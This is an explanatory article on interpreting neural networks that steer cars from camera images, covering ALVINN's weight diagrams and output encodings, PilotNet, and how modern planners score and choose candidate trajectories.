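# Interpreting neural networks that steer a car from camera pixels

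## Networks that steer from camera images, and what it means to explain them

An end-to-end driving network is a single neural network trained to turn camera images directly into a driving command, such as how sharply to steer. The older approach to self-driving cars uses separate programs to find lane markings and other cars, plan a path, and turn the steering wheel, and engineers write the rules for passing results from one program to the next. An end-to-end network has no such hand-written rules. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, thousands in the earliest networks and billions in some recent ones, until its commands are close to a competent driver's.

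According to Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, the main advantage of the older design is that an engineer can find the module at fault when something goes wrong. If the car drifts, for example, the engineer can check where the lane detector placed the lane. An end-to-end network may well contain something that works as a lane detector, but it isn't labeled, and finding it takes research. ALVINN and PilotNet, two networks from the history of the field, are small enough to show what researchers have to work with.

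### ALVINN

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Dean Pomerleau's first version, from 1988, took in a video image and a laser range-finder image and had 45 output units. In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) settled on a simpler network with one input image of 30 by 32 pixels, 4 hidden units and 30 output units.

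A digital image is a grid of pixels. A colour camera records the amounts of red, green and blue at each pixel, so a colour image consists of three grids of numbers, called input channels. ALVINN's software merged the three channels into one. It then averaged a small random sample of the pixels in each 16-by-16 block, which shrank the picture from 480 by 512 pixels to 30 by 32 and gave the network 960 input numbers. It also rescaled the brightness so that the darkest 5% of pixels became −1, the brightest 5% became 1, and the rest fell in between.

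All 960 go to each of the 4 hidden units, so called because they sit between the input and the output. Every connection has a weight, a number that training sets. The hidden unit multiplies each pixel value *x* by the weight *w* of its connection, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and puts the total through a fixed nonlinear function *f*:

*h* = *f*(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉₆₀*x*₉₆₀)

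The result *h* is the unit's activation. After training, the weights are fixed and only the activations change from image to image. Each of the 30 output nodes then does the same sum over the 4 hidden activations. The middle node stands for driving straight ahead and the nodes to either side for sharper and sharper turns, and the van steers in the direction where the activation peaks. In *ALVINN*, a set of lecture slides on the thesis, Waibel counts 3,994 weights, including constants: 961 × 4 into the hidden units and 5 × 30 out of them.

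There are so few weights that a person can read them and trace a complete path from pixels to steering command. In a network that Pomerleau trained on a single-lane road of constant width, one typical hidden unit has positive weights from a road-shaped region on the left of the image and to the output nodes for a sharp left turn. If the van drifts to the right, the road appears on the left of the image, the unit's activation rises, and the van steers left, back towards the middle of the road.

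It helped that the task needed only four hidden units. Pomerleau tried networks with up to two hidden layers and up to 70 hidden units. Steering got worse with fewer than four units, especially on highways, where the useful cue is a thin painted line. Adding more than four made training slower, and the extra units tended to duplicate others, responding to the same images and pushing the steering the same way.

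### PilotNet

A quarter of a century later, a group at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a far larger network for public roads. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) called the system DAVE-2 in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, but it soon became known as PilotNet. Its input is a colour image from one forward-facing camera, split into one brightness channel and two colour channels. The network has nine layers: a fixed layer that normalises the image, five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, in which, as in ALVINN, every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer. The output is a single number, 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius in metres. A bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02 if it turns right and −0.02 if it turns left. The group chose 1/*r* because the radius becomes infinite when the car drives straight, while 1/*r* passes through zero.

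The convolutional layers are new. Each has a set of small filters instead of a separate weight for every pixel. A filter is a patch of weights, 5 by 5 in PilotNet's first three convolutional layers and 3 by 3 in the last two. The network places a filter over one corner of the image, computes the weighted sum there, moves the filter by a pixel or two, and repeats until it has covered the image. The results form a new grid, the feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. A filter that responds to a border between light and dark will detect the edge of the road wherever it appears in the image. The next layer applies its own filters to the stack of feature maps, just as the first did to the colour channels, so deeper layers can respond to larger and more complicated arrangements.

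PilotNet has about 250,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers) but some 27 million connections, so on average it uses each parameter about a hundred times per image. This reuse makes the network harder to interpret. Each of ALVINN's input weights applies to one spot in the image, and the weights form a rough picture of a road when laid out on the image grid. PilotNet applies each 5-by-5 filter across the whole image, so the filter's weights can't show which part of the road mattered. To find that out, one has to put an actual image through the network and trace the effects. The result is usually shown as a heat map, laid over the image to mark the regions with the most estimated influence.

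### Driving models in 2025 and 2026

Both networks are now out of date. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) report in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that PilotNet by then produced a trajectory, the path the car should follow, instead of a single steering value.

NVIDIA's current driving models, the Alpamayo family, have far more inputs and outputs. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that receives images from several cameras at several moments, along with a record of the car's recent motion. It outputs 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature (PilotNet's 1/*r*), ten per second, which define a 6.4-second trajectory. It also writes a short text linking the driving decision to its causes in the scene. In the tests of *CausalDriveBench* (2026), the later Alpamayo 1.5 receives sixteen images, from four cameras at four moments. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient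 Trajectory Generation* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1 has 27 transformer blocks, the repeated multi-layer units of most modern AI models, in its vision part and 36 in its language part, compared with ALVINN's one layer of four units. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents a compact version for use inside a car, but even this has 2 billion parameters, about half a million times as many as ALVINN. It writes out its reasoning only when needed and takes 160 to 190 milliseconds from pixels to trajectory.

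Researchers still use smaller models without language. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) releases one with 68 million parameters. Its inputs are the front camera's current image, another from a second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, a few points along the route. Cars can also use sensors other than cameras, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues from the company's experience with driverless cars that cameras alone are not enough.

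### Learning by imitation

ALVINN and PilotNet both learned by copying a human driver. Each training example pairs an image with the steering command *y* that the driver gave at that moment. The network computes its own command *ŷ* from the image, and PilotNet's training program measures the error as the average of (*ŷ* − *y*)² over the examples. Back-propagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and the program adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Learning consists of repeating this process many times. ALVINN needed about five minutes of training, while a person drove the van along the training road at about 4 miles per hour. The PilotNet group had collected about 72 hours of driving data by March 2016, and trained the network only on stretches where the driver was keeping to a lane.

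A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain hardly any examples from which a network could learn to steer back to the middle. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau made 14 shifted copies of every image, in which the van appears further left or right, and corrected the steering command for each. The PilotNet group did much the same using two extra cameras. Bojarski and colleagues report that the group at first shifted images without rotating them, and its test robot followed a path for a few tens of metres and then wandered off. Adding rotated images fixed the problem.

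Most end-to-end driving systems still learn from logs of human driving, according to *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026). The paper presents a camera-only system that also learns by imitation, but instead of human drivers it copies a program that learned to drive by trial and error in simulated traffic.

The error formula poses a problem for interpretation because it contains only the two commands. Lanes, kerbs and oncoming cars do not appear in it, so any cue that brings *ŷ* closer to *y* is as good as any other. A low error shows that the network has found some cues that go with the driver's steering on the training roads, but not which ones.

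### Correlation and intervention on a dirt road

In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes training ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a distinct ditch along its right side. The network drove well in the direction of training but swerved from side to side in the other direction. Pomerleau traced the swerving to the network's hidden units, which responded only weakly to the road itself and relied heavily on the position of the ditch, which was now on the left.

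The training data could not have prevented this. Suppose the edge of the road appears *e* pixels to the right of the image's centre, the correct steering command is *k* × *e* for some constant *k*, and the ditch always lies *w* pixels beyond the edge, at *d* = *e* + *w*. One network might compute *k* × *e* from the road edge, and another *k* × (*d* − *w*) from the ditch. The two give the same command on every training image, so their training error is identical, and someone watching them drive could not tell them apart either. Because the ditch and the road edge always move together, both networks' commands are perfectly correlated with the ditch's position, even though only one network uses it. More recordings of the same road in the same direction would only add more examples of the same correlation.

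Telling the two networks apart requires breaking the link between the positions of the ditch and the road, for example by editing the image so that the ditch moves by 3 pixels and the road stays put. The ditch-following network's command then changes by 3*k*, while the road-following network's command stays the same. A deliberate change of this kind, made to see how the output responds, is called an intervention. It can also be made inside the network, by altering an activation instead of a pixel. Driving the dirt road backwards was a crude intervention. It moved the ditch to the other side but also changed the rest of the view, so the swerving alone would not have identified the ditch as the cause.

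Open-loop testing, which scores a network on recorded images, has the same weakness as the training error. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) cites driving experiments in which networks given the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better but drove worse in closed-loop testing, where a network's steering affects the images it receives next.

### Four questions about one steering command

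Researchers have disagreed about whether a driving network can be explained at all. One of the central claims of Pomerleau's thesis is that neural networks "are not just black boxes". Bojarski and colleagues, writing about PilotNet in 2020, thought it was usually impossible to understand fully how a large network produces its output, and saw this as a trade-off for good performance. The views differ partly because PilotNet is larger than Pomerleau's networks, but also because "explain" can mean several things. It can mean showing which pixels mattered, what internal feature they activated, how that feature changed the output, or whether the cue is a good reason to steer. A network may be explainable in one of these senses and not in another.

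The pixels that influenced the network on the dirt road were mostly those of the ditch. *CausalDriveBench* distinguishes "active" objects, which affect the driving at that moment, from "dormant" ones, which are in view but do not affect it. Even a correct map of the influential pixels does not show which feature in them the network used. It may have responded to the ditch's dark interior, its near edge, or a strip of grass beside it, and each of these cues would fail on a different road.

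In early work on PilotNet, Bojarski and colleagues looked for road features inside the network by displaying the feature maps of its first two layers for two images. For an unpaved road, the maps clearly showed the road's outline, and for a forest without a road, they showed mostly noise. The group concluded that the network had learned from steering commands alone to detect useful road features. The maps are good evidence that the outline is present in the early layers, but weaker evidence that the steering depends on it, because a feature can be strongly active and have almost no effect on later layers.

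To show that a feature affects steering, one has to trace it forward to the output. In ALVINN, this means multiplying the hidden unit's activation by its outgoing weight to each output node. In PilotNet, several layers lie in between, and the group that built it noted that the network can't be cleanly divided into a part that extracts features and a part that steers. Intervening on activations is useful here because one can suppress the feature without changing the image and see whether the car would still turn.

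Even if we knew the full path from ditch to hidden unit to steering command, we would still have to decide whether a ditch is a sensible thing to steer by, and the network's weights do not contain the answer. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees (2026)* gives a standard example from braking. If the training images include the dashboard, a network can learn to brake whenever the brake light there is on. The correlation is real, but the light comes on because the driver has braked for a hazard, so a network that relies on the light will not stop for the hazard. Recognizing that the brake light is a bad reason to brake, and that a painted lane line is a good reason to steer, requires knowing how roads and cars work.

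## How a steering direction is chosen from the output nodes

ALVINN produces 30 numbers for each image, and a short piece of code outside the network turns them into one direction for the van to follow. Anyone explaining a left turn therefore has to choose whether to explain the activation of one node, the position of a peak across several nodes, or the curvature sent to the steering wheel. The choice depends on the output encoding, which is the scheme for representing a direction as activations, and on the decoding rule, which converts the activations back into a direction.

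### Three encodings

In his thesis, Pomerleau compared three encodings. The simplest gives each of the 30 nodes its own direction. During training, the node nearest the correct direction has a target of 1 and all the others have −1. To steer, the code picks the direction of the node with the highest output. The van can therefore take only 30 directions, and a node that is never the right answer in training learns to stay off. The targets can also change abruptly between nearly identical images. If the road moves by a pixel or two, one node's target may drop from 1 to −1 while its neighbour's rises from −1 to 1.

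The second encoding uses a single output node whose activation varies from −1 for a sharp left turn, through 0 for straight ahead, to 1 for a sharp right turn. The code multiplies the activation by a constant to get the curvature. For example, if an activation of 1 stands for a curvature of 0.07 per metre, an activation of 0.2 gives 0.014 per metre, which is a right turn with a radius of about 71 metres. PilotNet also uses this kind of encoding, with a single output of 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius.

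The third encoding, which Pomerleau adopted, spreads the answer over several nodes in the shape of a hill. The target for node *i* is

*x*ᵢ = exp(−*d*ᵢ²/10)

where *d*ᵢ is the distance, counted in nodes, between node *i* and the correct direction. This bell-shaped curve is called a Gaussian. The correct direction can lie between two nodes. If it lies exactly halfway, the nodes on either side have targets of 0.98, and the next ones out have 0.80, 0.54, 0.29 and 0.13. Pomerleau found the constant 10 by trial, and it makes the hill fall to half its height about 2.6 nodes from the peak. When the road moves slightly in the image, the hill slides slightly along the row and no node's target changes much.

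Pomerleau used two methods to find a steering direction from the hill of activation across the output nodes. In an earlier paper, he found the strongest node and took the centre of mass of the activations around it, which is the average position of those nodes, weighted by activation. In his thesis, he slid an ideal hill along the row of nodes and chose the position with the smallest sum of squared differences from the actual activations.

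The rule for reading the output nodes affects the steering direction. In this example, the nodes are numbered by their distance from straight ahead, with negative numbers on the left, and each step increases the curvature by 0.005 per metre. The hill of activation is centred 2.4 steps to the right, which is a curvature of 0.012 per metre and a radius of 83 metres. Nodes 0 to 5 have activations of 0.56, 0.82, 0.98, 0.96, 0.77 and 0.51. Node 2 is the strongest, so the strongest-node rule gives a radius of 100 metres. The centre of mass of the whole hill is at 2.4, which gives the correct radius of 83 metres. The activations of nodes 2 and 3 are so close that a tiny change in the image could make node 3 the strongest. The radius from the strongest-node rule would then jump to 67 metres, while the centre of mass would barely move.

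The two rules call for different explanations. Under the strongest-node rule, an explanation has to show why node 2 was more active than node 3. Under the centre-of-mass rule, it has to account for the position of the centre of mass rather than node 2's activation. Suppose a bright patch of road makes every node in the hill 10% stronger. The patch raises node 2's activation but has no effect on the steering, because the centre of mass stays where it was.

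### Which encoding steered best

Pomerleau trained networks with each encoding on 100 images of a single-lane paved road and tested them on 66 images from another stretch of the same road. To reduce the influence of the random starting weights, he trained four networks per encoding and averaged their results. He measured error as the average absolute difference between the network's steering curvature and the human driver's.

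| Encoding | How the code reads it | Mean error (per metre) |
|---|---|---|
| One node per direction | Strongest node | 0.00399 |
| Single graded node | Scaled activation | 0.00474 |
| Hill across 30 nodes | Best-fitting hill | 0.00297 |

A curvature error *e*, held for a distance *s*, moves the vehicle sideways by about ½*es*². Over 20 metres, that is 0.6 metres for the hill and 0.95 metres for the single node. The networks with one node per direction also needed 160 passes through the training images, compared with 80 for the others.

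This is a small test on one road, and Pomerleau gives no figures for how much the four networks in each group differed. He also changed the encoding and the decoding rule together, so some of the extra error with one node per direction may come from rounding to the nearest of 30 directions. The poor result for the single graded node does not apply to larger networks, since PilotNet later steered on public roads with one output number.

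The encoding also changed what the hidden units learned, which matters more for interpretation. All the networks had four hidden units and received the same images, but the network with a single graded output node in effect had only one. Each hidden unit in that network had just one outgoing weight, so it could only push the steering left or right. Units 1 and 3 were nearly identical, and both responded to a road on the left. Units 2 and 4 responded to a road on the right and were units 1 and 3 with the signs reversed. The reversed pair added nothing new, because when the road was on the right, units 1 and 3 had negative activations, which their negative outgoing weights turned into the same push to the right that units 2 and 4 gave.

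With the hill encoding, a hidden unit has 30 outgoing weights and can favour several directions at once. One unit in Pomerleau's example favoured everything from straight ahead to a moderately sharp left when its activation was positive, and either a sharp left or a moderately sharp right when it was negative. The single-node network alone doesn't show that steering along this road takes only a left-or-right detector, because that detector is partly a product of the output encoding. The same images produced more specific units when the encoding allowed them.

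### Two hills at a fork

The encodings differ most when there are two good answers. Suppose the van comes to a fork and two hills appear, one centred 6 steps to the left with a peak of 0.9 and one centred 6 steps to the right with a peak of 0.8. With the step size used above, the branches have curvatures of −0.03 and 0.03, or radii of 33 metres. The strongest node is on the left, so the van goes left. The centre of mass around the strongest node gives the same answer, and so does the best-fitting hill. The centre of mass of all 30 nodes, however, is

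(0.9 × −6 + 0.8 × 6) / (0.9 + 0.8) = −0.35 steps

That is a curvature of −0.0018, which is almost straight ahead, into whatever stands between the two branches.

A single graded node can't avoid this kind of averaging. Pomerleau points out that image features calling for a sharp left lower its activation and features calling for a sharp right raise it, so together they produce a value in the middle, which means straight ahead. Training can teach the same mistake. Suppose that half the drivers in the recordings take the left branch and half take the right. The average squared error of a network that answers *ŷ* is then

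½(*ŷ* + 0.03)² + ½(*ŷ* − 0.03)² = *ŷ*² + 0.0009

The error is smallest when *ŷ* = 0, so a network that minimizes it will drive between the branches.

ALVINN produced two peaks across its output nodes at a real fork. Pomerleau connected the network to a program that had a rough map and only had to supply instructions such as "turn right". Given that instruction, the system steered by the right-hand peak. It completed a 400-metre course with three intersections.

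NVIDIA's group later made a similar change to PilotNet. According to Bojarski and colleagues, the early version could not plan a route, and a human driver had to take over at intersections. The steering angle also described the car's path poorly, because the same angle produces different paths depending on the car and the slope of the road. By 2020 the network produced seven trajectories: one for staying in the lane, four for the first and second halves of lane changes to the left and right, and two for the left and right sides of a split in the road. A navigation system outside the network chose among them. If such a car takes an exit ramp, examining the network can explain the shape of its path along the ramp, but not why it left the highway, because the navigation system selected the exit.

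### The shape of the hill as a warning

A hill also carries information that a single number can't. When the network sees a familiar road, its activations closely match an ideal hill. On an unfamiliar road the peak flattens, and at a fork there are two peaks. Pomerleau used the mismatch to estimate how far he could trust the steering. His measure is

*E* = Σ(*n*ᵢ − *n*ᵢ*)²

where *n*ᵢ is the total input to node *i* before the squashing function *f*, and *n*ᵢ* is the total that would produce the best-fitting ideal hill.

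He used the totals because *f*, the hyperbolic tangent, levels off as it approaches 1, which compresses differences between high activations. The total has to grow by 0.81 to raise an activation from 0.95 to 0.99, but only by 0.05 to raise it from 0.50 to 0.54. A slightly flattened peak, often the first sign of trouble, is therefore far easier to see in the totals than in the activations.

The average correlation between *E* and the actual steering error was 0.82 with the hill encoding in repeated trials on several types of road. It was only about 0.3 with one node per direction. Pomerleau's explanation is that a network with the hill encoding combines many weak cues, such as the positions of several road edges, and a well-formed hill appears only when most of them agree. A network with one node per direction has to separate almost identical images, so a few pixels can switch a node fully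 on.

The map program used a jump in *E* to detect that the van had reached an intersection. When Pomerleau ran several networks side by side, each trained for a different kind of road, the system could use *E* to find the one with the best-shaped hill and follow it. It also switched from a video network to a laser network this way when the camera signal failed.

A well-formed hill does not prove that the network has interpreted the scene correctly. Pomerleau gave a network trained on artificial two-lane roads an image in which a large section of the right-hand lane marking was missing, as it might be at an exit. The hill was slightly closer to ideal than on a normal image. When the hill does lose its shape, the cause is rarely clear from the shape alone. A passing car that hides the centre line could flatten the peak, and so could a gap in the edge line. Finding the cause requires explaining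 the flattening, with *E* as the number to explain instead of the steering direction.

### Regressed outputs today

Some current models still use regression, meaning that they output the steering command directly, as PilotNet did. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network from the company comma.ai that takes in camera images and outputs a desired curvature and acceleration. In road tests with 500 users, the network controlled only the steering, and a conventional cruise-control program set the speed. Explaining how the network controlled the car on those drives therefore requires explaining only the curvature output.

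The same network also outputs lane lines, road edges, the position of the car ahead and a planned trajectory with five alternative versions. Goff and colleagues note that the lane lines and road edges are only for display and are never part of the steering policy. A map of the pixels that influence the lane-line output might look convincing because all the influence falls on the painted lines, but it wouldn't explain the steering.

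Averaging also remains a problem for regression, though it isn't always harmful. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) studied networks that output waypoints, the car's future positions at fixed time intervals. The networks learned from a program that drove in the CARLA simulator at one of four target speeds: 0, 7, 18 or 29 kilometres per hour. The network's own speeds were spread over the whole range in between. For instance, it slowed down when approaching a green light, as if averaging the case where the light stays green with the case where it turns red.

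Jaeger and colleagues then had the network output a path and, separately, a probability for each target speed. When the car used the most probable speed, it hit other vehicles 1.25 times per kilometre. When it used the average of the speeds, weighted by probability, it hit them 0.83 times per kilometre, close to the 0.70 of the original waypoints. Averaging stopping and driving gives a slow speed, which is often sensible, but averaging left and right at a fork leads to a crash. The probabilities also make the output easier to explain, because a single speed of 14.5 could come from equal probabilities for 0 and 29 or from a high probability for a speed near 15.

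### Choosing among candidate trajectories

*Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the strongest end-to-end planners now generate a set of candidate trajectories, score each one, and follow the one with the highest score. This is ALVINN's strongest-node rule applied to whole trajectories instead of steering directions.

The candidates may come from a fixed list. *SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles, which gives 262,144 possible trajectories. Scoring them all in detail would take too long, so the network first scores paths and speed profiles separately, keeps 20 of each, and then scores the 400 combinations. In training, the target for each path is proportional to exp(−λ*D*), where *D* is the mean squared distance from the human driver's path and λ is a constant. This is nearly the formula for ALVINN's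 hill, except that the distance is between paths on the road instead of nodes in a row, and the targets add up to 1.

For the final choice, the network of Sun and colleagues predicts several sub-scores for each trajectory and combines them with the formula of NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark. In the benchmark's first version, the formula is

score = *N* × *A* × (5*T* + 2*C* + 5*P*) / 12

*N* stands for avoiding collisions, *A* for staying on the drivable area, *T* for keeping a safe time to collision, *C* for comfort and *P* for progress. Because *N* and *A* multiply the other terms, a low value for either can give a trajectory a low score even when its other values are high.

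Other planners generate new candidate trajectories for each scene. The network in *PlanWAM* (2026) proposes several, and training corrects only the one closest to the human driver's. At a fork, one candidate can therefore learn the left branch and another the right, instead of a single candidate averaging the two. A separate part of the network learns to score every candidate on six measures of driving quality.

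Diffusion planners generate each candidate trajectory by starting from random noise and removing it step by step until a plausible trajectory is left. The planner in *A Unified Candidate Set with Scene-Adaptive Refinement via Diffusion* (2026) scores these trajectories together with those from a fixed list and follows the best one. Because the starting noise is random, the same image can produce different candidates on different runs, and a left turn may be partly due to chance. To explain a particular drive, researchers have to rerun the planner with the same random numbers. They need many runs to find out what makes it turn left more often in general.

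A planner may have no explicit score to explain. According to *MeanFuser* (2026), some planners rank their candidates with handwritten rules and others with a learned scorer, but its own final module either selects a candidate or builds a new trajectory from the candidates, without scoring them explicitly. One then has to explain the coordinates of the final trajectory, as in regression. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), by contrast, one part of the network gives each candidate a likelihood and other parts predict rule-based scores, so "the score of the left turn" could refer to several numbers.

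### Generating and choosing

If a planner goes straight when it should have turned left, it may have scored the left turn too low, or it may never have generated a left turn to score. An explanation of the scores can reveal only the first fault.

*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) separates choosing a trajectory from generating the candidates by hiding the video from the scorer while keeping the candidates and all other inputs the same. Restoring the video raised the quality of the chosen trajectory by 4.41 points on NAVSIM's 100-point scale for the planner's initial proposals, and by 3.20 points for its refined ones. Since the candidates did not change, the gain must come from using the video to choose. The scorer still did not always choose the best candidate. In the full system, the best available candidate averaged 99.61 points and the chosen one averaged 94.93.

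This planner's candidate sets nearly always contained an excellent option, so the gap of almost five points suggests that the scorer limited its driving more than the candidates did. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* suggests that the opposite is often true of such planners.

Planners also seldom choose the candidate closest to what the human driver did. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a single-camera planner that proposes 50 trajectories, predicts how far each will be from the human's, and follows the one with the smallest prediction. On average, its choice was the 16.7th closest of the 50. In *Improving While Deployed* (2026), the two best selectors found the closest of 133 candidates 12.65% and 12.12% of the time. The choices are better than these figures suggest, because with so many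 candidates, several may be almost the same, and picking the third closest may make no difference on the road. Of the two selectors, the one that found the closest candidate slightly more often had the larger average distance from the human's trajectory.

### Why left rather than straight?

When a system picks the direction with the highest score, its choice depends only on the differences between scores. If a sunny road raises every candidate's score by the same amount, the car still steers the same way. An explanation of why the left turn scored 0.91 would include the sunshine, even though it had no effect on the decision. It is better to explain why the car chose left rather than straight by examining the left score minus the straight score, because anything that affects both equally cancels out. In ALVINN, this is the difference between the activations of two output nodes, so a hidden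 unit that raises both equally doesn't affect it.

For example, a car approaching a parked van can steer left around it or continue straight. The sub-scores for these two candidates are invented, and the NAVSIM formula above combines them.

| Candidate | *N* (no collision) | *A* (drivable area) | *T* (time to collision) | *C* (comfort) | *P* (progress) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
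| Straight | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

Comfort adds equally to both scores, and progress favours going straight. If we give the straight path the left path's value for *N*, its score rises to 0.86, which is still below the left path's score. If we also give it the left path's *T*, its score rises to 0.94 and the car goes straight. So the car went left because of the predicted collision risk, and both terms that measure that risk were needed. The next step would be to find which pixels lowered these terms, and whether those pixels belong to the van.

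The explanation for a steering direction also depends on which alternative it is compared with. At a fork, the sight of a road on the left can explain why the car went left rather than straight, but not why it went left rather than right, since there is a road on the right too. The car may have gone left because that branch is slightly wider, because of an instruction from the map or, in a planner that samples, by chance.

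It is more useful to compare the chosen trajectory with the highest-scoring candidate that does something different, such as staying in the lane or braking, than with the runner-up. Gagvani and colleagues use the gap between the best and second-best scores as one of their measurements, but if those two candidates are both left turns that differ by a few centimetres, the gap has little to do with the decision to turn left.

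When a network predicts curvature by regression, there is no score for another direction to subtract. Explaining why the curvature is −0.02 rather than 0 therefore requires comparison with a second image, such as the same scene with a van removed. The choice of second image matters as much as the choice of alternative does for scores. If the lane markings also differ, the comparison can't separate their effect from the van's.

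A contrast between two candidates' scores leaves out anything that changes all the scores equally. If fog lowers every candidate's score by the same amount, the difference between left and straight stays the same and the explanation omits the fog, even though it may be a good reason to slow down or hand control back to a person. The overall level of the scores, like the shape of ALVINN's hill, therefore needs a separate explanation.

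## How colour channels and pixels connect to the output nodes

The hill of activation across ALVINN's output nodes comes from four hidden units, which receive 960 pixel values. To see why the hill is on the left, one can follow the connections backwards from the nodes to the hidden units and then to the pixels. A colour camera adds another step, merging the red, green and blue channels. ALVINN's software normally did this with a fixed formula, but Pomerleau also trained a network to do it.

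### Three weights for three colours

The simplest way to merge the channels is to average them, which gives the picture a black-and-white camera would take. Shadows cause trouble in such a picture, since a stretch of road under a tree can be darker than the grass beside it. Pomerleau relied on the fact that a shadow changes a pixel's brightness much more than its colour. His formula is

*p* = *B*/255 + *B*/(*R* + *G* + *B*)

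where *R*, *G* and *B* are the amounts of red, green and blue, from 0 to 255. The second term is blue's share of the pixel's total. Paved roads contain a lot of blue, while grass, dirt and yellow centre lines contain little. Three invented pixels show the effect.

| Pixel | *R*, *G*, *B* | Average | *B*/255 | Blue's share | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlit road | 120, 120, 130 | 123 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
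| Shadowed road | 40, 42, 55 | 46 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Grass | 80, 120, 50 | 83 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The grass falls between the shadowed and sunlit road in average brightness, so no brightness cut-off separates it from both. Any cut-off on *p* between 0.40 and 0.62 does. The formula needs both terms because *B*/255 barely separates the shadowed road from the grass. Blue's share does separate them, but it makes the shadowed road look brighter than the sunlit road, because the light in a shadow comes mostly from the blue sky and the camera was more sensitive to blue in dim light. Blue's share also fails on a hard-packed dirt road through softer dirt of the same colour, where only the brightness differs.

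For the experiment, Pomerleau left out the formula and gave the network three images of 30 by 32 pixels, one for each colour. They fed an extra layer of 30 by 32 hidden units, each of which received only the red, green and blue values at its own position. All 960 units shared the same three weights, so each one computed the total

*w*ᵣ*R* + *w*ᵍ*G* + *w*ᵇ*B*

and passed the result on to the usual four hidden units and 30 output nodes. Back-propagation adjusted the three colour weights along with all the others, with the correct steering direction as its only guide.

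The network learned a strong positive weight for blue and negative weights for red and green. This is close to the hand-made formula, in which more blue raises both terms of *p*, while more red or green lowers blue's share. At the sunlit road pixel in the table, one extra unit of blue raises *p* by 0.0057, and one extra unit of red or green lowers it by 0.00095. The weighted sum that best approximates *p* near that pixel therefore has weights in the ratio 6 (blue) to −1 (red) to −1 (green). For the three pixels, 6*B* − *R* − *G* is 540, 248 and 100, which ranks them in the same order as *p*. The match is only approximate because a weighted sum can't divide one number by another, so halving the light on a pixel halves the sum but leaves blue's share unchanged.

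Training took six times as long as with the ready-made image, and the larger network ran more slowly when driving. Pomerleau went back to the formula and cited the experiment as evidence that it was reasonable, since the network had arrived at something similar by itself.

The three colour weights are the same at every pixel, so they can't favour left or right. The next layer can, because its weights depend on position. A bluish patch on the left of the image raises the merged values there, which can activate a hidden unit with positive weights from that region and so raise the left-turn nodes. The same patch on the right can steer the van right. The effect of a colour on the steering therefore depends on where it appears in the image.

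### Reading a weight diagram

Pomerleau used weight diagrams to trace the rest of the path, from merged pixels to output nodes. Each diagram shows the weights of one hidden unit. The 960 incoming weights form a 30-by-32 grid, with each weight at the position of its pixel, and the 30 outgoing weights form a separate row. Light squares are positive weights and dark squares are negative. The unit's activation is highest when the image is bright where the weights are positive and dark where they are negative, so the grid is a rough picture of what the unit detects. The row shows which steering directions the unit supports when it is active.

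Suppose an image is only four pixels wide, and a hidden unit has the weights 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. A bright road on the left gives the pixel values 1, 1, −1 and −1. The weighted sum is 2, and the hyperbolic tangent turns this into an activation of 0.96. If the outgoing weights are 0.8 to a left-turn node and −0.6 to a right-turn node, the unit adds 0.77 to the left node's total and subtracts 0.58 from the right node's. When the road moves to the right side of the image, the activation becomes −0.96 and both effects are reversed, so a unit that detects road on the left also helps the van steer right.

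The typical hidden unit from the network trained on a road of constant width is a single-road filter. It favours a sharp left when the road is on the left. Its outgoing weights are strongly negative for sharp right turns, and also for slight left turns, because a road far to the left calls for a sharp turn. The middle of the road-shaped region contains several negative weights. Pomerleau concluded that the unit combines two standard image-processing methods, finding a region and finding its edges, and that the road's borders affect the unit more than the centre does. The label "road on the left" is fair but incomplete, because the unit also has some positive weights on the right of the grid and three weakly positive weights to the slight-right nodes. A road just right of centre therefore activates the unit a little, and the unit weakly supports a slight right turn.

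Another unit from the same kind of network is a two-road filter. Its positive input weights form two overlapping roads, one slightly left of centre and one slightly right. Its positive outgoing weights also form two groups, one for a slight left turn and one for a slight right. When the unit is active, it raises the output nodes for both turns, so other hidden units determine which way the van turns. Looking only at the left road and the left-turn weights would miss half of what the unit does. Pomerleau found that filters for one, two or three roads were the most common kind in networks trained on roads of constant width.

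Training on roads of varying width produced a different kind of unit. In one typical diagram, the weights change abruptly along a diagonal line on the left of the grid, so the unit detects the left edge of the road. Its weights are negative on the road side of the line, so it responds to a road darker than its surroundings. The diagram in Pomerleau's 1988 paper supports this reading. That version of ALVINN had an extra input for whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and the unit's weights to and from this signal were also consistent with a dark road.

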